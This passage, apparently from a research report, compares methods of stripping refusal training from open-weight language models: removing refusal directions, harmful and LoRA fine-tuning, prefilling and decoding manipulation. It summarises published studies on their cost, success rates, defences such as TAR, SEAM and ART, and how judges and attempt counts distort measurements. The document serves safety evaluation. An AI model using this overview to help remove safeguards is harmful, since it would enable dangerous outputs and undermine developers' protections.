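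Young edited every model with three methods that remove one or more directions, and the smallest pair with a fourth. He also used the newer method, which instead uses optimisation to fit a small change to each matrix. All the methods had the same limited search budget and the same cap on how far the edited model could drift from the original on harmless requests. An automated judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

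| Pair (older and newer release) | Unedited models | After removing directions | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

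Young concludes that removal has not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after the direction-based edits, though the optimisation-based edit worked on both. In the Mistral Small pair, the newer model refused more before editing, but the edits removed that advantage. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model held up better against the optimisation-based edit, which was supposed to overcome such resistance.

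Some of these differences are probably noise. Young ran most of the searches only once. When he repeated the ten searches on the smallest pair, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. He estimated this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits clearly exceeded it under both. Gemma's increase after direction-based edits also depended on the choice of test requests. It came entirely from 200 malicious-code requests that Young had compiled himself, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma model refused less than the older one.

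A determined person may also be able to remove more of a model's refusals than these tests did. Young tested eight modified copies published by other people, and four refused less than his own best version of the same model. On Qwen3.8-27B, a published copy refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, against 14.0% for Young's best. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the model that had looked most resistant, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. An edit can also fail. After one direction-based method, Gemma-4-31B refused as often as before, but the optimisation-based edit cut its refusal rate to 0.6%, so an auditor who tried only the first method would have concluded that the model was robust.

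Young turned off the models' reasoning for all of these tests, so the results do not show how the newer models would behave when they reason first. He also relied on automated judges, and nobody has checked his main judge against human ratings of edited models.

Developers could deliberately make models resist the removal of their safeguards, and Young cites several defences that researchers have tried on small models. In one, they repeatedly erased the refusal direction during safety training so that the model learned to refuse without it. This cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In another, they trained the model to write longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. Removing the direction then lowered its refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. These defences target methods that look for a direction, and Young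 recommends testing them against optimisation-based removal, which does not depend on finding one.

It is unclear whether deliberate training of this kind explains the OLMo result. One possible cause is that newer models begin their refusals in more varied ways. According to a study Young cites of a small OLMo model, this spreads refusal over more dimensions and weakens an edit that removes only one. Young did not measure this in his own models, and the newer releases also differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training data.

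### What harmful fine-tuning changes

Harmful fine-tuning uses the same process by which the developer taught the model to refuse, but with compliant answers as the examples. In the notation used above for prefilling, training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gives the tokens of the example answer a low probability. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This calculation is the gradient, and the software repeats it for many batches of examples.

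Fine-tuning pushes harder on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. The push on the correct token's score, before the model converts its scores into probabilities, is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.1% and each later token 90%. The push is then 0.999 on the first token and 0.1 on each later one. Early in harmful fine-tuning, much of the push therefore falls on the opening of the answer, which is the part that refusal training mainly changes.

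This helps to explain why so few examples are enough. The model already has the knowledge for most answers and can follow instructions, so the examples only have to make it stop refusing. They also reinforce each other, because if one direction largely controls refusal for many kinds of request, a weight change that weakens it for one request weakens it for the others too. After Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 examples, none of its answers to the harmful test requests contained a stock refusal phrase. The judge rated 8% of the answers safe, compared with 15% when they erased the refusal direction instead.

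Two other findings are more evidence that safety training makes a small, concentrated change, which a little more training can reverse. Arditi and colleagues cite researchers who trained a model to be less toxic, then undid the training by rescaling a small number of weights. Young cites work which found that the weights most important for safety make up about 3% of a model's parameters and are largely separate from those that matter for general usefulness.

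Fine-tuning has no built-in limit on what it changes besides refusal. Every token in the example answers affects the weights, so the model can also pick up the answers' style, length and format. After Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, it became better at predicting the answers in a standard set of ordinary instructions. They suspect that the example answers, which another model had written, happened to resemble that set. Orthogonalization removes one direction and teaches the model no new style, though it can also affect the quality of the answers.

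An attacker can also combine training with a jailbreak. In tests with *TamperBench*, such "jailbreak-tuning" was typically the most severe attack.

### How low-rank adapters cut the cost

Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the software must store a gradient for every weight, and usually further running statistics. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

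new W = W + BA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, each contains 10,000 numbers, so training adjusts 20,000 numbers, 2% as many as W contains. The holder can then merge BA into the weights or keep A and B in a separate adapter file.

However, BA can change the matrix's output only along a few directions (10 in this example). This restriction hardly matters for removing refusal, because the change that orthogonalization makes, r(rᵀW), is the product of a single column and a single row and would fit into the smallest possible adapter. The success of orthogonalization helps explain why LoRA works so well for this purpose: on many models, the change needed is small enough for an adapter to hold.

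In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and from a Mistral model. Meta had invested heavily in the Llama models' safety training. The researchers used a version of LoRA that also compresses the fixed weights, which let them train on a single graphics processor (GPU). The largest Llama model then refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets and kept its scores on two general tests of ability.

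A year later the cost had fallen much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard fine-tuning on one GPU removed the safeguards of Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes for under $0.50, and those of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. Removing the smaller model's safeguards on a free cloud service took half an hour. By the paper's estimate, removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

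At these prices, computing cost no longer keeps anyone from fine-tuning a model of this size, and some researchers now try to train models so that later harmful fine-tuning has little effect. Young cites evidence that the success of these defences is easy to overstate, because small changes to the attack can reverse the result. Kuo and colleagues showed with abliteration that models resistant to one kind of weight change can remain vulnerable to the other.

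### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

People often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, such as answering customers' questions or writing in a particular style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this can weaken refusals even if nobody intends it. Training on harmless, commonly used data sets made models less safe, though training on harmful examples had a larger effect. The problem also affects hosted models, since some companies let customers fine-tune them.

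The loss formula suggests why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In a typical instruction data set, nearly every example pairs a request with a helpful answer. Training on it makes helpful openings more probable in general, and the data contains no refusals to counteract this. The weights that support refusal can also shift as the model learns the new task. Harmless examples do less damage than harmful ones, probably because they do not train the model to begin a compliant answer to a harmful request.

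Data that looks harmless may also contain harmful examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found harmful samples in the training data of LLaVA, a family of models that accept images as well as text. With the same data, the versions trained with LoRA gave harmful answers more often than those with all their weights retrained, even though LoRA trains only a small number of parameters. Both versions were about equally helpful. The paper suggests that LoRA learns more efficiently from a few examples, including harmful ones. Training again without the harmful samples nearly eliminated the gap between the two methods but restored only part of the models' safety.

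A company that adapts an open-weight model therefore has to test its safety again rather than rely on the developer's tests, even if the company trusts its own data. A low refusal rate in a published copy does not by itself prove that someone removed the safeguards on purpose.

### What each method demands of the attacker

Both methods are now cheap, and they differ most in the data they need. Orthogonalization requires a few hundred example requests but no harmful answers, while harmful fine-tuning requires the answers as well. Arditi and colleagues, who did both, describe the training as straightforward and say the real effort goes into making a good set of examples.

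| | Weight orthogonalization | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Example requests, without answers | Harmful requests with compliant answers |
| Computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model | Under $5 (Arditi and colleagues) | Under $2.50 (*Badllama 3*) |
| Time | About 5 minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters and an hour for the largest (Arditi and colleagues); a median of 18 minutes for 22 to 32 billion (Young) | About 10 minutes for 8 billion parameters (Arditi and colleagues); 45 minutes for 70 billion (*Badllama 3*) |
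| Skill | Little where an automated tool works on the model; more where it fails | Ordinary experience with training software, and the ability to assemble good examples |

The times cover only computing, not preparing data or checking the result. They also come from different hardware and years, so a gap of a few minutes between methods means little.

Orthogonalization once required some understanding of model internals. Young reports that fully automated tools are now publicly available, so anyone with suitable hardware can use the method without understanding the mathematics. But the tools can be unreliable. They measure success mainly by counting refusal phrases, and in Young's tests this count differed from the judge's verdict by an average of 7 percentage points per model. An unskilled user may not notice that an edit has failed or damaged the model, and may not know what to try next.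 The optimisation-based edit works on some models where simpler edits fail, but it took a median of 81 minutes per model.

Fine-tuning needs more preparation but relies on fewer assumptions about the model. Training changes the weights in whatever way makes the example answers more probable, so it does not require that refusal lie along one direction or that the matrices write to the residual stream without rescaling. Many developers use the same skills to adapt models for legitimate work. Fine-tuning is therefore probably more dependable when a new model has an unfamiliar design.

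These cost figures come from models with no more than 72 billion parameters, which people can run on modest equipment. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and needs far more memory even to run, so attacking it would take more hardware and cost more. The cost for the largest open-weight models is less certain.

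## How reliably each route works

Most papers on these attacks report an attack success rate, but these rates are usually a poor basis for ranking the routes because they come from different judges, sets of requests and numbers of attempts. Any of these differences can change the rate more than the choice of attack does.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers differ in how many answers they allow for each request.

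A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for decoding manipulation on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a rival attack that searches for characters to add to the request. But Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers to each request for their own attack, keeping the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, and only one answer for the rival. With 392 answers, a request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

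Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the attack on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate per answer stayed at about 20% under every setting except the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success per answer for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to a small value, which can make at least one success likely over many attempts. Decoding manipulation therefore seems to do little for a single answer, and most of its effect comes from sampling varied answers many times.

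Plain repetition can also rival more elaborate attacks. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of the test requests when asked once with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues made the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had succeeded on 88%, as scored by a different judge.

Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. Some of the "harmful" requests in that comparison were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the comparison's ten requests about political activity. On a test set like this, measured success rates are high even for a model that refuses sensibly.

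Judges make two kinds of error, and together these determine the measured rate:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − true rate).

Differences in a judge's errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose both models answer harmfully half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The same can happen when comparing attacks. For example, attacks that make a model produce garbled or invented text can trigger more false alarms.

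Real judges differ by much more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human raters on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, flagged fewer harmless answers but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. At these rates, on a set with 100 harmful answers, the classifier would count about 117 successful attacks and the least sensitive chat model six or seven.

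The chat-model judges were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer, without changing the harmful text, reversed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. A single refusal sentence at the start accounted for much of the effect. This is a particular problem for judging attacks on open-weight models, because the attacked models may combine a refusal or warning with the harmful content.

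### How success grows with attempts

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 23% over five attempts and 99.7% over 115. An attack that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore have a reported success rate close to 100%.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. But a model may almost always refuse some requests and refuse others only half the time, and very different patterns can produce the same 5% average.

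| How an average of 5% arises | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 23% | 99.7% |
| Most requests have a chance near zero, and a few a much higher one | 5% | 19% | 68% |
| One request in 20 always succeeds, and the others never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for describing how probabilities vary, with illustrative parameters of 0.4 and 7.6. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model jailbreaks with the same kind of curve in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They show that the share of requests on which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a success chance close to zero. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of attempts removes only about a quarter of the remaining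 failures.

Feng and colleagues used this formula to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. The average error was under two percentage points (the paper gives both 1.66 and 1.25), compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks by success rate can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

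Predicting the success rate over many attempts from a few trials is also risky for a single request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that estimating the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the measured one-attempt success rate, gives a biased result. If a request fails in all of ten trial runs, its measured rate is zero, and the formula predicts that no number of attempts will ever succeed. A better method is to generate many more than k answers and calculate how often a random group of k would include a success.

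Varying the attack between attempts, for example by using 115 different prefills, does not make the attempts independent. If a model's reasoning identifies a request as dangerous, many of the prefills will probably fail for the same reason.

### Prefilling and orthogonalization on the same models

Kuo and colleagues ran prefilling and weight orthogonalization on the same models, with the same requests and judge. Their main test used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with only its ordinary refusal training and two with an added defence against harmful fine-tuning. One defence, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. The other, SEAM, trains the model so that any later harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability.

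The requests came from three public collections, and the prefill was the same generic phrase of agreement for each one. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Requests | Model version | No attack | One fixed prefill | Orthogonalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
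| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Orthogonalization looks far stronger than prefilling here, and SEAM offers little protection against it. The TAR model resists orthogonalization better, but on HarmBench it gave harmful answers 29% of the time without any attack, compared with 7% for the ordinary model. Adding the prefill to the edited models strengthened the attack in some cases and weakened it in others.

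However, the prefill attack had only one attempt at each request. For orthogonalization, the researchers made 96 edited copies of the model, each with a change to a single layer, and counted a request as a success if any copy answered it harmfully. The 85% is therefore an upper limit on any single copy's success rate.

#### The effect of the attempt budget

Kuo and colleagues also tested smaller budgets on the two defended models, either picking edited copies at random or taking those that ranked best on a separate set of requests. The table gives the results for SEAM on BeaverTails, with an added row for what independent attempts would achieve at the same starting rate.

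| Number of edited copies | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 4% | 16% | 26% | 39% | 73% |
| Independent attempts at 4% each | 4% | 18% | 34% | 56% | 98% |
| Picked by earlier success | 58% | 69% | 70% | 72% | 73% |

Trying more random copies raises the success rate much more slowly than it would if each copy's success were independent, because most copies perform poorly and some requests fail on nearly all of them. Choosing copies by their earlier success makes most repeated attempts unnecessary. A single well-chosen copy answered 58% of the requests, and adding nine more raised that to 70%.

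Choosing a single copy did not always work so well. On SEAM, the best-ranked copy succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests, although five copies together reached 90% on HarmBench. On TAR, one chosen copy succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests, 30% of AdvBench requests and 40% of HarmBench requests.

The paper reports inconsistent figures for TAR. For the full search over 96 copies, the main results give 33% on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench, while the table on attempt budgets gives 77% and 68% for what it describes as the same search. The BeaverTails figures match in both places. TAR's HarmBench rate without an attack was 29%, so depending on which figure is right, orthogonalization either added almost nothing or more than doubled it. For SEAM on the smallest Llama model, three tables give 38%, 43% and 23% for what appears to be the same test, so small differences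 in this study deserve little weight.

#### Smaller models and other families

On BeaverTails, the fixed prefill worked better on the smaller models. It raised the ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama's rate from 16% to 37%, and the 1-billion-parameter model's from 15% to 30%. On the 3-billion model, orthogonalization alone reached 59%, and adding the prefill raised that to 89%.

Among the models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, Google's Gemma was the easiest to edit, with a success rate of 93% after orthogonalization. A Qwen model with SEAM reversed the general ranking: the prefill succeeded on 34% of requests and orthogonalization on 16%. Which attack is more reliable therefore depends partly on the model and how its developer trained it to refuse.

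#### Fine-tuning and orthogonalization side by side

In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kuo and colleagues compared orthogonalization with harmful fine-tuning, again using BeaverTails requests but with a different judge. They also tested their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates orthogonalization during training.

| Model version | After harmful fine-tuning | After orthogonalization |
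|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Orthogonalization beat fine-tuning on the ordinary model and on both older defences. But the comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can do, because the researchers followed a procedure from earlier work on defences and fine-tuned on mostly harmless examples. An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to include harmless examples.

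Orthogonalization's success rate against TAR was 26% in the main test and 83% here. The two tests used different judges and different selections of requests, but the ordinary model's rate rose only from 85% to 99%. TAR therefore appears to resist orthogonalization in the main test but not here.

ART lowered the success rate of orthogonalization by 34 percentage points but did not change that of fine-tuning. TAR helped mainly against fine-tuning. Even with both defences in place, attackers still succeeded at least 43% of the time.

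### Fine-tuning with a thorough search

*TamperBench* tests fine-tuning more thoroughly. It covers 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including base models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The researchers ran nine attacks on each model:

- fine-tuning on harmful examples, once with all the weights and once with LoRA;
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French;
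- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests that carry a particular added wording;
- fine-tuning on harmless data, again once with all the weights and once with LoRA;
- an attack on the model's internal representations, which leaves the weights unchanged.

An automated search tried 40 training configurations for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. The researchers discarded every fine-tuned model that lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and reported the most harmful of the rest. The 10% limit is relative, so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%.

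The cap exists because a model can become less useful as it becomes more compliant. Without it, the search picked a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model rarely refuses, but it is unlikely to help anyone with a difficult task. The cap is not exact, because the researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions and random error alone can move the score by about two points.

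The harmfulness score is StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its answer was. It is not the share of requests that succeeded. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, averaged 0.85 after harmful tampering and still refused about 10% of requests.

#### Results across models and attacks

At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74 within the cap. One kind of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, but its lead was small. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA.

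The smallest models scored somewhat lower, mainly because their answers were vaguer and less convincing. They refused about as often as the larger ones. In preliminary tests with a shorter search, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so larger models do not seem harder to change in this way.

The added defences hardly helped. The published TAR model's highest score was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

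Some defences worked against a weaker attack that used a short training run on data that was only 2% harmful. A tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But every version the researchers tuned this way still scored at least 0.82 after full-strength LoRA fine-tuning.

The choice of judge also affected these results. The figures above come from a chat model that scored answers against written criteria. When a smaller model trained to predict such scores was the judge, the average after harmful attacks was 0.76 instead of 0.85 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.62 instead of 0.76 for Qwen3-4B. With this smaller judge, the published TAR model averaged only 0.41, which would suggest considerable protection if its loss of ability were ignored.

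#### What the representation attack covers

The ninth attack adds artificial vectors to the model's input and repeatedly adjusts them to draw out harmful answers. It is an inference-time attack because it does not change the stored weights. It had only a mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

This is weak evidence that inference-time attacks are less reliable than fine-tuning. The researchers did not run a 40-trial search for the representation attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The representation attack also works differently from prefilling and decoding manipulation, which are not among the nine attacks.

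Orthogonalization is not among the nine either, although *TamperBench* describes removing refusal directions as a type of attack that its software implements. The paper's results therefore support strong claims about fine-tuning but do not allow a direct comparison with orthogonalization.

### Why the prefill results differ

Kuo and colleagues tested a fixed prefill that succeeded on at most 20% of requests to their ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, while Struppek and colleagues reported success rates close to 100% on much larger models. The two findings are compatible because the studies used very different attacks and rules for counting successes.

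The fixed prefill was one of the weakest kinds. Generic phrases of agreement also did badly in the tests by Struppek and colleagues, even with five variants per request. Phrases that named the topic of the request averaged 47.1%, still well below the best strategy.

Much of the rest of the gap comes from the number of attempts allowed per request, which was one in Kuo and colleagues' study and up to 115 in Struppek and colleagues'. The studies also used different models, requests and judges, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the gap each factor explains.

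The unequal number of attempts also affects the comparison between prefilling and orthogonalization. On SEAM with BeaverTails, the prefill succeeded on 6% of requests and one edited copy picked at random succeeded on 4%, so the two attacks were about equally poor with one untested attempt each. Orthogonalization did better when the attacker could test many copies and keep a good one. A prefill attacker could also test many phrases and keep a good one, but Kuo and colleagues did not try this.

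### Single answers and persistence

A user who runs an unmodified model may have to try repeatedly for every new request, while someone who changes the weights can search once for a good copy and then ask it each question a single time. The 40 trials in *TamperBench* are a one-time search of this sort, whereas the 115 prefills may have to be tried again for each request. The 96 edited copies in the study by Kuo and colleagues could be either, depending on whether the attacker settles on one copy or keeps using all of them.

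For a single answer, changes to the weights seem clearly more reliable than decoding manipulation. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, Llama-3 8B gave few safe answers after either orthogonalization or fine-tuning. Erasing the refusal direction at run time should work at least as well as orthogonalization. In the rerun by Chouldechova and colleagues, about four in five answers under changed decoding settings failed as attacks.

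Prefilling falls between these in reliability, and where exactly depends on the phrase and the model. Over five attempts, a well-chosen phrase is nearly as reliable as a modified copy on some models. It is less clear how reliable a single prefilled answer is, because the main figures of Struppek and colleagues all allow several variants.

The difference between the routes narrows with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is about 1.2 at 85% and 20 at 5%. On a private computer, 20 attempts take little time and electricity, and there is no account monitoring, so a low success rate per attempt protects an open-weight model less than a hosted one.

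Repeated attempts still have a drawback, because a person who lacks the knowledge to write the answer may also be unable to pick out a correct one from many plausible mistakes. A modified model that complies at the first attempt removes much of this sorting, but its answer still needs to be checked.

Repeating an attack also doesn't help with requests whose chance of success is practically zero. Changing the attack can raise that chance, as the tailored prefills did for the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next. Fine-tuning has raised it most consistently in tests so far, since no model in *TamperBench* resisted all of its attacks, but those results also came from the most thorough search.

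## What each route costs in output quality

An attack success rate mainly measures whether a model stopped refusing, and the answers can still be wrong, vague or incoherent. Some of these failures come from gaps in what the model learned, but an attack can also make the model worse at using what it did learn. Inference-time attacks and fine-tuning seem to differ in how much of this damage they do.

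### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to measure this damage on harmful requests. Grading the answers takes expert knowledge, and the grader also needs to know how well the same model would have answered if it had never learned to refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then attacked these refusals and checked whether the answers were right. They call the loss the jailbreak tax:

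tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without refusals.

Accuracy under attack counts only the problems the model answers, so the tax does not depend on how often the attack fails. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but solves only 60% of those it answers under attack, the tax is one third.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They told the model in its system prompt to refuse a subject, or fine-tuned it to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which set off the model's real safety training. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check that the odd wording alone did not cause mistakes.

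"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight attacks, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B. One attack, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request until the target model complies, cut accuracy on school mathematics by about 91%. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers. Attacks with similar success rates could differ widely in how much accuracy they lost. On math problems reworded to sound harmful, the loss reached 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

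The wrong answers can look convincing. In one example, the attacked model worked through a pay problem step by step, misapplied some of the raises and got 7 instead of 20. A judge that checks for detailed, compliant text would probably count an answer like that as a success.

Of the eight attacks, only fine-tuning is also among the five routes compared here, and its good result may overstate how well it preserves output quality. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions and answers from the subject it had learned to refuse, so the training also gave it practice for the test. Harmful fine-tuning gives no such practice in the subjects tested later.

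### The Safety Gap Toolkit

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) compares orthogonalization and fine-tuning on the same models. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They orthogonalized each model where they could, and fine-tuned copies of it on 51 harmful examples, 50 harmless ones and 1,000 harmless ones.

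They measured three things:

- *Compliance* is the share of 1,111 dangerous requests, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, that the model answered, according to an automated judge.
- *Knowledge* is accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless facts. The researchers took whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so they got an answer even from a model that would have refused.
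- *Quality* is how well the model answered 100 harmless trivia questions in its own words, as rated by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The table gives compliance on the biology requests and quality, both in per cent. "Fine-tuned" means fine-tuned on the harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance, original | Compliance, orthogonalized | Compliance, fine-tuned | Quality, original | Quality, orthogonalized | Quality, fine-tuned |
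|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 67 | 58 | 80 | 81 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 85 | 70 | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 99 | 78 | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | not tested | 80 | 97 | not tested | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75 | 92 | 79 | 87 | 82 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 93 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 88 |
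| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 98 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 89 |

Most of the original Llama models almost never complied with the biology requests, while the original Qwen models complied with 20% to 75% of them. Orthogonalization raised compliance to at least 98% in every model with at least 7 billion parameters. On the biology part of WMDP, which tests knowledge, the Llama models scored between 57% and 85% depending on size, and neither orthogonalization nor harmful fine-tuning changed any of these scores by more than about a point.

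The two routes differ most in output quality. It fell by at most 2 points after orthogonalization, except on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, where it fell by 5. Fine-tuning lowered it on every model. Dombrowski and colleagues put the typical loss from fine-tuning at 10 to 30 points, but their individual results range from 5 to 23. The test had only 100 questions, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

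The quality loss from fine-tuning may come partly from the training examples. Some of the sample answers printed in the paper offer help and then ask the user several questions, and a model that learns to answer this way will do badly at trivia. A larger or better-written set might reduce the loss. These results therefore show the effect of a quick, cheap fine-tuning run, and a careful attacker could probably lose less quality.

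Fine-tuning on harmless data also removed many refusals. After training on the 1,000 harmless examples, the largest Llama complied with 77% of the biology requests, up from 3%, even though many of those examples showed a polite refusal. The largest Qwen also lost some knowledge in this longer run, with its accuracy falling from 84% to 80% in biology and from 63% to 54% in cybersecurity.

Orthogonalization failed on the smallest Qwen model because the researchers found no direction that controlled refusal without also disturbing harmless answers. They also could not make a good orthogonalized version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, partly because their software did not support a model of that size on their hardware.

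#### Multiplying compliance by accuracy

Dombrowski and colleagues combine two of these measures into one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Suppose a model answers 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. If someone removes its safeguards and it complies with 95% of those requests, the score is 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. The model's knowledge is unchanged, but its user can now get at most of it. The difference between the two scores, about 0.77, is the "safety gap".

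The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models grow. For harmful fine-tuning, it is 0.32 for the smallest Llama in the table and 0.65 for the largest, but the increase isn't steady. Llama 3.3 70B has a gap of 0.49, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.53, because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. A small gap can therefore mean that the original safeguards were weak, so the score after removal is a better guide to how harmful the modified model is.

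The score is also a rough proxy, for several reasons:

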